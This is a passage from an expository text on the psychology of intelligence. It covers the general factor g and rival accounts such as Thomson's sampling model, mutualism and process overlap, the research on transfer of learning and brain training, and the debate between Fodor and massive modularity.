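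The American psychologist Howard Gardner went further in the 1980s and argued that people have several distinct intelligences. His list includes musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence, along with the more familiar linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial kinds. The idea resembles Gall's vertical faculties. It is popular with teachers, but most psychologists who work with tests reject it because it has little empirical support. They point out that linguistic, mathematical and spatial tests correlate with one another, and that even music correlated with every school subject in Spearman's data. Skill in using the body may be less closely related to *g*, but part of the dispute is whether to call it intelligence.

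The correlations show that Gardner's familiar intelligences don't vary independently from person to person. They are much weaker evidence against separate mechanisms, because separate mechanisms can also produce correlated scores.

### The same correlations without a general power

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw this as early as 1914. He imagined a mind made of many small elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of the bonds it uses. The bonds are independent, so a person's strength in one does not predict her strength in any other.

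Suppose vocabulary draws on 6,400 of 10,000 elements, and arithmetic draws on 4,900, or 49%, at random. Arithmetic should then use about 49% of vocabulary's 6,400 elements, so the two share about 3,136. The two scores correlate only because of these shared elements. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals: 3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56.

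The number of elements doesn't matter as long as it is large. If two tests draw on shares *p* and *q* of *N* elements, they have about *pqN* elements in common, and the correlation is *pqN* ÷ √(*pN* × *qN*), which simplifies to √(*pq*). When mental rotation draws on 36% of the elements and digit recall on 25%, the formula gives every figure in the table above. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find one factor that accounted for 43.5% of the variance and might take it for a general power, although we built this mind without one.

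In Thomson's model, the factor corresponds to the sum of all a person's elements. Vocabulary correlates with that sum at √0.64, or 0.8, which is its loading. The sum is like a person's wealth, which may be a useful figure even though it consists of a house, a pension and some shares. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that the model therefore just restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and adds that Thomson himself didn't offer it as an accurate description of the mind. Tredoux has a point about single strength, since both Spearman's and Thomson's models rank people by one total. But the models differ completely about uniformity. *Measuring mental capacity* calls them "statistically indistinguishable" but says they give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

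A large general factor is not very surprising. If all the correlations in a table are positive, factor analysis must find a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This is a theorem of algebra, so it applies to AI models' benchmark scores as well as to schoolchildren's test scores. The theorem doesn't guarantee the factor's size, so *g, a Statistical Myth* simulated a thousand tables of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor described 47% of the variance, about as much as *g* does in real tests. The average fell to 29% when the simulation allowed no correlation above 0.5.

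The computer generated only positive correlations, but algebra doesn't require real correlations to be positive. Test designers are partly responsible for the pattern, since they tend to keep tests that correlate with the rest and drop those that don't. But nobody designed the classics exams at Spearman's school to correlate with a pitch test on a one-stringed instrument. The positive correlations still need an explanation, and Thomson's random sampling is only one candidate.

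In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report three objections to the sampling theory from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two prominent defenders of *g*. First, some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards look like nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, but if every test drew on elements from all over the mind, any injury should harm all abilities a little. The third objection is serious, but it counts against random sampling, not against the idea that tests overlap.

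### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call mutualism. They ask the reader to imagine a survey of several lakes. Lakes with clean water might also have more kinds of plants and fish, so that some lakes are better than others on every measure. A statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist would not look for a substance that causes it. Clean water helps the plants, and the plants help the fish. The measures correlate because the parts of the lake support one another.

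Abilities could do the same in a growing child. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies for solving problems, and good strategies let the child use her memory more efficiently. In the model, each ability starts low and grows towards a limit of its own, *K*, which depends on things like the size and speed of the relevant part of the brain. Other abilities push it past that limit. With only two abilities, which help each other to a degree *M*, the growth of the first follows this equation:

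rate of growth of *x*₁ = *a*₁*x*₁(1 − *x*₁/*K*₁) + *a*₁*M**x*₁*x*₂/*K*₁

The first part is ordinary growth that slows as the ability nears its limit, and *a*₁ sets its speed. The second part is the help from the other ability. The two parts cancel and growth stops when *x*₁ = *K*₁ + *M**x*₂. The second ability follows the same rule with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped.

Suppose *M* is 0.2. Anna has a limit of 10 for memory and 6 for strategies, while Ben has a limit of 6 for both. Anna's memory ends up at 11.7 and her strategies at 8.3, whereas Ben reaches 7.5 on each. Anna and Ben have the same limit for strategies, but hers end up better because her stronger memory improved them more. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and are uncorrelated, the finished abilities would correlate at 2*M* ÷ (1 + *M*²), or about 0.38.

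These equations contain no general quantity. Van der Maas and his colleagues say the result holds even if some abilities don't help each other, and even if some compete, as when a child who spends every evening on chess has no time for the violin. But the model requires that improving one ability often improves others. If that rarely happened, something else would have to explain the correlations.

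### Processes that overlap

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea of overlap but drop the random sampling. In their process overlap theory, tests draw on two kinds of processes. People use executive processes to keep a goal in mind, direct attention and hold back distracting responses, and they need them for nearly every demanding test. Other processes handle only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Tests of all kinds correlate because they share executive processes. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain the narrower group factors in the same way, since two verbal tests also share verbal processes that a spatial test does not require.

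The executive processes are a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of the rule halfway through a shape puzzle will get it wrong, however well she pictures the shapes. She will probably also lose track of a long verbal analogy and get it wrong, despite her large vocabulary.

On this theory, *g* doesn't correspond to any one ability. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, therefore treat an IQ score as an index of several abilities, much as a price index summarises what many goods cost. But the theory also includes executive processes that serve words, numbers and shapes alike. These are horizontal faculties, and a defender of uniformity could reasonably claim them as partial support for the spotlight picture, though on this theory no single one of them fully explains why scores on different tests correlate.

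### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Finding more positive correlations between tests won't decide between these accounts, because they all predict them. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests, as an idea for future work, a way to tell Thomson's account from Spearman's. If two factors underlie ten tests, then people's scores, with the effects of luck removed, must all lie on a flat plane in the ten-dimensional space of possible results. A model with thousands of elements imposes no such limit. Random errors in real scores would make the plane hard to see.

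Children's development offers a better test of mutualism. If abilities start out unrelated and become correlated by helping each other, the general factor should grow stronger as children get older. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined test results from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to about age ten, but most or all of the increase could have come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. The study therefore did not confirm mutualism, but it did not rule it out either, because by two and a half a child's abilities have already had a lot of time to influence one another.

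Researchers can also follow the same children over time to see whether a gain in one ability comes before a gain in another. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 primary school children in China three times and concluded that associative learning (forming and reorganising links between pieces of information) and fluid intelligence strengthen each other over time. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a comment on their work, used simulated reanalyses to argue that the data don't support such a definite conclusion. Three measurements of 160 children provide limited data for separating the effect of each ability on the other.

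Process overlap theory has had mixed results. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports an experiment in which people did worse on difficult matrix puzzles when a second task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied only their short-term storage for sounds or images. Kovacs and Conway would predict this, but someone who believes in a single general power could say that executive control is that power.

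*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) reanalysed data from tests of how well people suppress responses, switch between tasks and clear old material from memory. The general factors in these tests reflected overall processing speed, which is closer to an old explanation of *g* than to a set of distinct executive processes. But according to Kovacs and Conway, speed accounts for only part of what tests in different subjects have in common, and attention may be responsible for much of its link with IQ.

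None of the competing explanations has been established over the others, and they could all be true. Mental abilities may overlap, help each other grow and also depend on a healthy brain.

### Correlations within animal species

If the correlations came only from schooling, animals should not show them. To test this, researchers have given sets of learning and problem-solving tasks to many members of the same species. In mice, the best-studied case, individuals that learn one task quickly tend to learn others quickly. Evidence from other species is thinner and less consistent, and some critics doubt that anyone has shown general intelligence in nonhuman animals. Comparing different species can't replace these tests, because chimpanzees might do better than lemurs on every task even if an individual chimpanzee's skill at one task did not predict its skill at another.

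The result in mice makes it unlikely that schooling alone explains the human pattern, but it does not show what the cause is. A timid or sickly mouse will do badly in every maze, however well it can learn, and Thomson's argument applies to mice as much as to people.

### From differences between people to one person's mind

*g* does not by itself show that each person has a general intelligence and uses it on every test. It describes a pattern across people, and the pattern within a person can be different or even opposite. For example, fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a given typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

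Kovacs and Conway give the example of John, who does better than most people on a vocabulary test and so will probably do better than most on mental rotation as well. The correlations support that prediction, but not the further claim that John used the same general ability on both tests. Brain injuries are better evidence on that question, because some damage verbal abilities while sparing spatial ones, and others do the reverse.

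Jensen, who believed in *g* more firmly than almost anyone, agreed that it is not a mental process. He said that a researcher could discover a process by watching one person but needs several people to discover a factor. He suspected that *g* reflected the speed of mental operations, a property that many different mechanisms could share, just as different machines in a workshop can run on the same voltage. Harmful mutations that affect many mechanisms at once would have a similar effect. Researchers have found some physical properties of this kind, but none explains most of *g*. The condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, accounts for about 10% of the differences in *g* between people.

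Because *g* describes differences between people, it does not exist where there are none. Kovacs and Conway remark that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody to compare her with.

A mechanism that works equally well in everyone doesn't contribute to *g*, because *g* reflects only differences between people. *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* (Kaufman, 2011) describes an experiment in which Kaufman and his colleagues gave people 70 problems about whether someone might have broken an "if-then" rule. Some rules were arbitrary, such as one that diet soda must come in a purple container. Others concerned physical danger or fair exchange between people. Far more people solved the problems about danger and exchange than the arbitrary ones. Special mechanisms for those subjects could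 explain this, but so could familiarity. Yet people with higher *g* were more accurate on all three kinds. A psychologist who looked only at who did better than whom would have seen a single general ability and missed the large effect of the subject on everyone's reasoning.

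## Whether learning carries over from one subject to another

A pupil who does well in French will probably do well in mathematics too, but another year of French would not necessarily improve her mathematics. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean the effect of learning one task on performance at another. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) give studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer, and studying it to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer. If redirection is right, far transfer should be common.

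### Marking words and judging areas

Nineteenth-century teachers often defended Latin and geometry as exercise for the whole mind. To test this kind of idea, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on several simple, measurable tasks, trained them on a similar one, and then repeated the tests.

In one experiment, five people practised marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*. They improved considerably, but much of the gain disappeared when they looked for other pairs of letters. Among these, accuracy improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each include a practised letter. After one person, W., spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, he needed 30% less time and made half as many errors. On other parts of speech he was only about 4% faster, and his errors rose from 15 to 50.

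Some results were more encouraging. Another person, T., also practised on verbs, and his errors on other parts of speech fell from 15 to 4. Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking any single record too seriously. Eight people who took some of their tests twice, with no training in between, were 5% to 14% faster the second time, though they missed more words, so a small gain in speed after training might have nothing to do with the training.

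In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, all but one had improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth attribute the exception to a habit of correcting for a known bias. Someone who notices that she usually guesses too low can add a little to every guess, whatever the shape.

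They found that skill was uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. That difference alone could be luck, since there were only ten guesses at each size. But in four of the six sets of guesses they examined, the jumps between neighbouring sizes were too large for chance to explain.

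Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably carries over only between tasks that share "identical elements". An element could be an idea, such as the remembered size of a standard rectangle, or a habit, such as a way of moving the eyes down a column. They also described the mind as "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". Their experiments, in which a few people marked words and estimated areas, are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

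The theory also has a weakness that later writers have not fully fixed. Nobody has a complete list of elements, so whenever transfer occurs, a defender can look for something the two tasks have in common and call it an element. The theory is testable only if researchers decide in advance how much two tasks overlap and use that to predict how much transfer will occur.

### Real and scrambled chess positions

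Four hours of marking words is a modest amount of practice. Chess masters have practised for years, so if long study of one subject strengthened memory in general, they should also be better at remembering things unrelated to chess.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated and extended de Groot's memory experiments with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then tried to rebuild the position on an empty one. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

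Short-term memory holds perhaps five items, so Chase and Simon reasoned that a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five, which they call chunks. For example, a castled king with its rook and the three pawns in front of it might be one item to a master and five to a beginner. They looked for chunks in the timing of the players' moves, assuming that a pause of more than two seconds meant a player was starting a new chunk.

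Even among positions from real games, the master's advantage depended on the kind of position. He complained that he could not get the sense of boards on which an exchange of pieces was half finished. His score rose from 62% to 81% on nine calmer positions. He recognised four of the nine games but remembered those hardly any better than the rest, so he was not simply recalling games he had seen before.

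Chase and Simon's result came from only three players and a handful of scrambled boards, and it turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest players remembered more than the weakest in every experiment except Chase and Simon's. The advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, remembered about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one.

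Gobet and Simon argue that this small advantage also comes from chess knowledge rather than a better general memory. A master knows so many patterns that a few will turn up by chance even on a scrambled board, much as someone with a large vocabulary will spot more words in a jumble of letters. In their computer simulations, a program that had learned more patterns from real games also recalled more of the random positions. They also report that leading masters tested in the 1920s beat other people only on tests that involved chess material.

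### Remembering 79 digits

The case of Steve Faloon shows more clearly what practice changes, because psychologists watched him acquire his skill from the beginning. Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* describes him as about as typical an undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped for. He listened to random digits at one per second and repeated them in order. If he got them right, the next list was one digit longer.

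One man could at first recall about seven digits, like most people. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 70 after 18 months. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which he wrote with Chase and Ericsson, reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and he turned the digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When digits made no sense as times, he turned them into ages or dates. For example, he remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3 years.

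This trick alone could not have taken him to 79 digits. If he could hold seven running times of four digits each, his limit would have been 28. He also learned to decide in advance how to divide a list, with groups inside larger groups, so that he could find each running time by its place in the plan. Another student invented an elaborate system of dates but never planned her groups, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. A second runner, whom the researchers taught Faloon's whole system, improved even faster than Faloon had.

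After Faloon had practiced with digits for three months, the researchers gave him letters instead, and his span dropped to about six consonants. He remembered digits as running times, which he couldn't do with consonants, and his short-term memory was no larger than anyone else's. This was one test of one person, long before he reached his best. But it is hard to see how a general improvement in memory could help with digits and not help at all with letters.

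The case also includes a kind of transfer. Faloon had learned about race times for his running, and he used that knowledge in a psychology laboratory because he noticed that running and the laboratory task both involved numbers. Thorndike and Woodworth could call this a shared element, although Faloon had to discover it for himself.

### Training the mind with exercises

If Faloon's practice improved only his memory for digits, perhaps he was practising the wrong thing. Many training programmes aim to improve working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In one popular exercise, the *n*-back task, a person watches a stream of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one, say, three places earlier. People need working memory for almost every difficult problem, so improving it should help with reasoning, language and mathematics. In 2008 one group of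 researchers reported that such training had raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and companies soon began selling similar exercises.

In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments, covering almost 22,000 people in total. They measured the benefit of training in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores are spread. An IQ scale has a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.1 would be worth 1.5 points.

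Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.30 standard deviations and on more distant abilities, such as reasoning and language, by 0.12. In experiments with active control groups, the improvements were smaller, at 0.24 for other memory tasks and 0.03 for distant abilities.

An active control group does something demanding that isn't supposed to improve the ability being studied, while a passive group just takes the tests twice. The difference matters because someone who has spent a month on exercises meant to sharpen her mind may try harder on the final test. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, explain that an active group should have expectations similar to the trained group's, so any remaining difference is due to the training itself.

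Published results also tend to exaggerate effects because a striking success is easier to publish than a failure. The typical experiment had about 20 people in each group. With so few, researchers can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, a very large improvement in intelligence. They would need about 175 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.3. Chance has therefore often helped produce the successes that small experiments report.

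Gobet and Sala give the far-transfer results for several kinds of training, before and after allowing for these problems.

| Training | Effect with all control groups | Effect with active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
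| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Video games with physical exercise, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer does not exist. The figures in the last column do not prove this, partly because Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero when none of their estimates gave clear evidence of an effect. The figure for chess is based on only three groups of children. The effect of musical training is also disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and colleagues' music data, argues that they did not properly separate near from far effects and that a significant benefit remains.

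Researchers also disagree about the control groups. Experiments with active controls may differ from the others in many ways, so it is better to look at experiments that used both active and passive controls. *Eye-Tracking Training Improves Inhibitory Control in Children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that a meta-analysis of such experiments found a negligible difference of 0.058 between the two groups. If that is right, raised expectations don't explain much. A more basic objection is that if every demanding mental activity did a little good, the active group would benefit too, and subtracting its gain would hide the effect researchers were looking for.

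Neither point is enough to support redirection, because the average far-transfer effect is only 0.12 standard deviations, or less than two IQ points, even with passive control groups included and no correction for unpublished failures. Redirection with "little loss" would require a much larger effect.

Near transfer follows the pattern that Thorndike and Woodworth expected. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 2,375 children, found that children gained more on other memory tasks the more those tasks resembled the training. This is better evidence for shared elements than an after-the-fact explanation. An experiment with 89 children, *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, reported a gain in exact calculation but none in estimating answers, and attributed the difference to how far each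 kind of arithmetic depends on what the children had practised. Each group had only about 30 children, though, so this result is less certain than one from a larger experiment.

### What a year of school does

Schooling is a much larger intervention than a few weeks of computer exercises, and it raises test scores more. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points.

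Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so higher scores among people with more education don't show that education raised them. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study that deal with this problem. Some compared people who had the same test scores as children but went on to different amounts of education, and these suggested a gain of about one point a year. Others looked at what happened when a government raised the school-leaving age and made a whole generation stay on, which gave about two points. The largest estimate, about five points, came from comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of lessons.

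The gains appeared in every broad type of ability examined, and in both youth and old age. This is the strongest evidence that learning can have wide effects. However, it is uncertain whether the gains keep adding up over ten or twelve years of school.

It is also uncertain whether schooling improves a general ability or many separate ones. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which many intelligence tests include. They also teach children to sit still, follow written instructions and look for the rule behind a series of examples. All of this helps on a test, so a broad gain in scores could consist of many cases of near transfer. Ritchie and two colleagues tested this possibility in 2015 with the scores of 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at about 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, not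 through *g*.

That result comes from one group of people schooled in the mid-twentieth century, and it relies on a statistical model of how their abilities are related. But it gives a plausible reason why school succeeds where brain training fails. Schools spend thousands of hours teaching many different things, so they don't need to find one exercise that improves everything.

### Learning many different jobs

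Test scores also help predict how well people will learn things the tests don't cover. In 1991 Malcolm Ree and James Earles published an analysis of about 78,000 US Air Force recruits training for 82 jobs. The general factor in the recruits' entrance tests predicted how well they did in training. Their more specific abilities, such as strengths in words or shapes, added little to the prediction and so were not much help in deciding which course would suit a recruit.

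Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reached a similar conclusion in an influential 1998 review of research on hiring. They estimated that general mental ability has a correlation of 0.56 with success in job training and 0.51 with job performance. The second figure would mean that ability accounts for about a quarter of the differences in performance between workers.

These figures are higher than the correlations researchers observe. A firm can usually measure the performance only of people it has hired, whose scores are likely to be more similar than those of all the applicants. This similarity weakens the observed correlation, just as height seems to matter little for reaching the top shelf in an office where nearly everyone is tall. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all the applicants.

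In 2022 Paul Sackett and his colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was much too large. Many of the studies tested people who were already in the job and had not been hired on the basis of the test, so their scores need not have been especially similar. Sackett's group estimated the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.31. Its later analysis, limited to studies from this century, put the correlation at 0.22. Some specialists still defend larger adjustments. At 0.22, ability would account for only about 5% of the variation in workers' job performance.

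The argument over these numbers is more about job performance than speed of learning. A clerk's output depends on how quickly she learned the job, but also on her manager, her health and whether she likes the work. The figure for training is more relevant to redirection and its rivals, but much job training takes place in classrooms and ends with a written exam, so a test that includes reading and arithmetic shares some elements with what it is supposed to predict.

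### Moving a skill and learning a new one

Whether a skill learned in one subject can be used in another is a separate question from whether whatever makes a person good at learning one subject makes her good at learning many. The evidence from training and the evidence from jobs seem to conflict only if we treat these questions as one.

Suppose a recruit trains as a radio operator and then as a mechanic, and finishes both courses in half the usual time. This suggests that she learns quickly, but not that the radio course helped her learn about engines. To test that, we would have to compare her with an equally quick recruit who went straight to the mechanic course. Sala and colleagues similarly argue that people who excel in several fields acquire knowledge faster in each one, but still have to learn each field separately.

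On this reading, the capacity to learn is broad, but most of what it produces is narrow. Research on experts suggests that this capacity may also work in a similar way across subjects. Gobet and Simon list studies of the board game Go, bridge, electronics, computer programming and basketball in which experts remembered meaningful material from their own field much better than novices did, but had no such advantage with scrambled material. Musicians and dancers, however, kept an advantage with some random sequences. If all these experts build up chunks by the same process, uniformity would be partly true of learning, even though redirection is mostly false of what is learned.

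As with *g*, though, a broad capacity to learn could come from several overlapping abilities and need not be one process.

Descartes claimed that the sciences are easier to learn all together than one at a time. This is reasonable for mathematics and physics, which use the same algebra, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for physics and Latin.

Most of these experiments could not have detected a more modest form of redirection, in which training in one thing gives no immediate advantage in another but makes it quicker to learn. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that they had measured how well people did a second task, not how fast they improved at it. The studies that Sala and colleagues collected have the same limitation, because they compared test scores immediately after training. A student who has learned to plan her revision or check her proofs may do no better than anyone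 else on the first day of a new course, and any difference would appear some weeks later.

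## The case for specialised mental mechanisms

Experts in chess, bridge and programming seem to build up their knowledge in much the same way, so at least some learning may be uniform across subjects. But nobody needs years of study to recognise a face or follow a conversation. If people have separate mechanisms for these tasks, then uniformity, the claim that people use the same mental process whatever the subject, is false for those tasks. Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and language are specialised but thinking is not. Evolutionary psychologists have since argued that thinking is specialised too.

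### Fodor's modules

In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) begins his explanation of modules with the blink reflex. If an old friend jabs a finger toward a woman's eye, she will blink, even if she is certain he would never hurt her. The reflex has no access to her beliefs about him. Her next chess move, by contrast, may depend on almost anything she believes about the game and her opponent, and even on whether she wants to win.

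Perception involves inference, as chess does, because the light that reaches the eye fits many possible scenes and the visual system needs extra assumptions to choose between them. But like blinking, it doesn't use everything the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines and wants the illusion to go away still sees one as longer. Fodor thinks this arrangement is obviously useful, since an animal that saw what it hoped to see would not survive long.

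He calls this property informational encapsulation and treats it as essential to a module. A module is like a small computer with its own database. It can use that database and current input from the senses, but not the rest of what the mind knows, even when that knowledge would correct a mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight other marks of a module from Fodor's book. A module typically works on one domain, runs automatically, finishes within about half a second, carries out its intermediate steps outside consciousness and produces fairly simple outputs. It also has its own place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular timetable. A system needs most of these marks, but not all, to count as a module. Understanding speech is a good candidate. An English speaker can't hear English as mere noise, and people who repeat speech as they listen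 to it can stay only a quarter of a second, or about one syllable, behind.

Critics doubt that perception is as closed as Fodor thought. If a cough replaces the first sound in "eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the sentence ends with "orange" they hear "peel". When two beeps accompany a single flash, people often see two flashes. Other apparent counter-examples involve judgement rather than sight. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. The difference disappeared in a later study in which people were told to report only how far away the target looked.

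The Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari hardly see it. Childhood experience therefore seems to shape the visual system, even though learning that the lines are equal doesn't change what an adult sees. A weaker form of Fodor's claim still holds, which is that perception uses much less of what a person knows than reasoning does.

### Why any belief may bear on any other

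Fodor's case against modules for reasoning depends on how people form beliefs. He calls belief formation "isotropic" because anything a person knows might turn out to be relevant to what they believe about something else. In the 1860s, for example, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used a calculation about the sun's heat to argue that the sun was too young for evolution to have happened as slowly as Darwin proposed. Fodor also calls belief formation "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well supported a belief is depends partly on the person's whole system of beliefs, for example on whether accepting it would make that system simpler.

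An encapsulated mechanism can do neither of these things, because it can't consult the rest of the system. So Fodor concluded that the processes people use to reason and decide what to believe are not modules. He was gloomy about this because he thought scientists make progress by isolating parts of a system, and a process that can draw on everything has no parts to isolate.

Everyday thinking is less thorough than science, but the argument requires only that people can sometimes connect distant subjects, which they plainly can. The philosopher Peter Carruthers replies that a module might use some outside information, as long as it can't use all of it. This is a reasonable definition, but it doesn't answer the argument, because reasoning would still not be modular in Fodor's sense.

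The argument also supports uniformity less than it seems to. It shows that reasoning has wide access to information, but not that a single process does the reasoning, since several different processes could use the same information.

### Specialised all the way through

The anthropologist Dan Sperber coined the term "massive modularity" for the thesis that the whole mind, including reasoning, is modular. He calls his own version extremist because it allows modules as small as a single concept (*In Defense of Massive Modularity*, 2001). Cosmides and Tooby are slightly more cautious in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994). They accept that some mechanisms may be general, but say that these would have been useless to our ancestors without many specialised ones alongside them.

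In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby explain flexible human behaviour as the product of many inflexible parts. They draw on William James, who thought that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. If each instinct solves one kind of problem, a creature with more instincts can solve more kinds.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that specialised mechanisms usually do better than general ones. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes if there is an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if there is a snake. A single alarm call wouldn't tell it which to do. This is a good reason to have three calls, but not necessarily three mechanisms, since one learning process might attach a different call to each predator.

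Arguments from efficiency show at most that natural selection would probably have favoured specialised mechanisms. Cosmides and Tooby give three arguments for a stronger claim, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive.

### Different problems, different kinds of success

The argument about success runs as follows.

1. A creature that learns by trial and error needs some way to tell success from failure.
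2. What counts as success, in terms of survival and reproduction, differs from one kind of problem to another.
3. No single general measure tracks all these kinds of success.
4. Therefore, a creature with only general ways of learning could not learn to behave as survival and reproduction require.

Family life is the best example. Sex with close relatives tends to produce unhealthy children, so avoiding it is a success. But avoiding relatives who need help is often a failure, because they share many of one's genes. A creature that generalised from the first case would avoid its family altogether.

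The obvious objection is that different goals don't require different ways of thinking. A taxi driver uses the same skills to reach the airport and the hospital. Similarly, a general reasoner with several inborn desires and aversions could work out how to satisfy each of them. For beliefs, at least, truth is also a standard of success that applies to every subject.

Cosmides and Tooby would reply that psychologists have paid too much attention to knowledge and too little to action. An aversion to sex with siblings is specific to one domain, and it is useless unless the person has some way to tell who her siblings are. This is a strong argument about motives, because people need inborn preferences about particular things, and probably inborn cues for recognising those things. But the same general reasoning could serve all these preferences, so the argument does little to weaken the claim that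 thought is uniform.

### What nobody could learn in one lifetime

The next argument extends Chomsky's claim that children hear too little speech to work out their language's grammar unless they already know something about what human languages are like.

1. A mind with only general ways of learning can know only what it can work out from experience.
2. Some of the behaviour our ancestors needed depended on facts that nobody could discover in a single lifetime.
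3. Our ancestors behaved in the required way nonetheless.
4. Therefore, their minds had specialised content that did not come from their own experience.

A person cannot learn from a fatal snake bite, and discovering the effects of inbreeding would take a long statistical study. Cosmides and Tooby's most detailed example is a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection favours helping a relative only if the helper's loss in reproduction is less than the relative's gain multiplied by their degree of relatedness, which is one half for full siblings.

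Suppose that helping her brother would cost Mary three units of reproductive success and give him five. Because they share half their genes, his gain counts for only two and a half from her side, so selection favours her refusing. Their mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours her encouraging Mary to help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Selection favours the brother seeking help even if it costs Mary nine, because half of nine is less than five. Mary can't learn when to help by observing her brother, and the people most likely to teach her have an interest in her helping more than selection favours in her. Natural selection can still produce the right tendency in Mary, because tendencies that spread more copies of the genes behind them become more common over thousands of generations.

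In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor objected to inferring modules from this argument. He pointed out that a completely general learning mechanism could contain a great deal of inborn knowledge, and that a reflex can be a closed mechanism while containing very little. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) develops a similar objection into what he calls the library model, in which the mind contains inborn bodies of information about particular subjects and a general process uses them, as one reader can use books on many subjects.

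The library model gives up content-independence but keeps uniformity. Cosmides and Tooby might reply that knowledge does nothing until some mechanism uses it, and that the mechanism has to suit the knowledge. But they say that a specialised mechanism may have special procedures, special representations "or both". If special representations are enough, their view is quite close to the library model.

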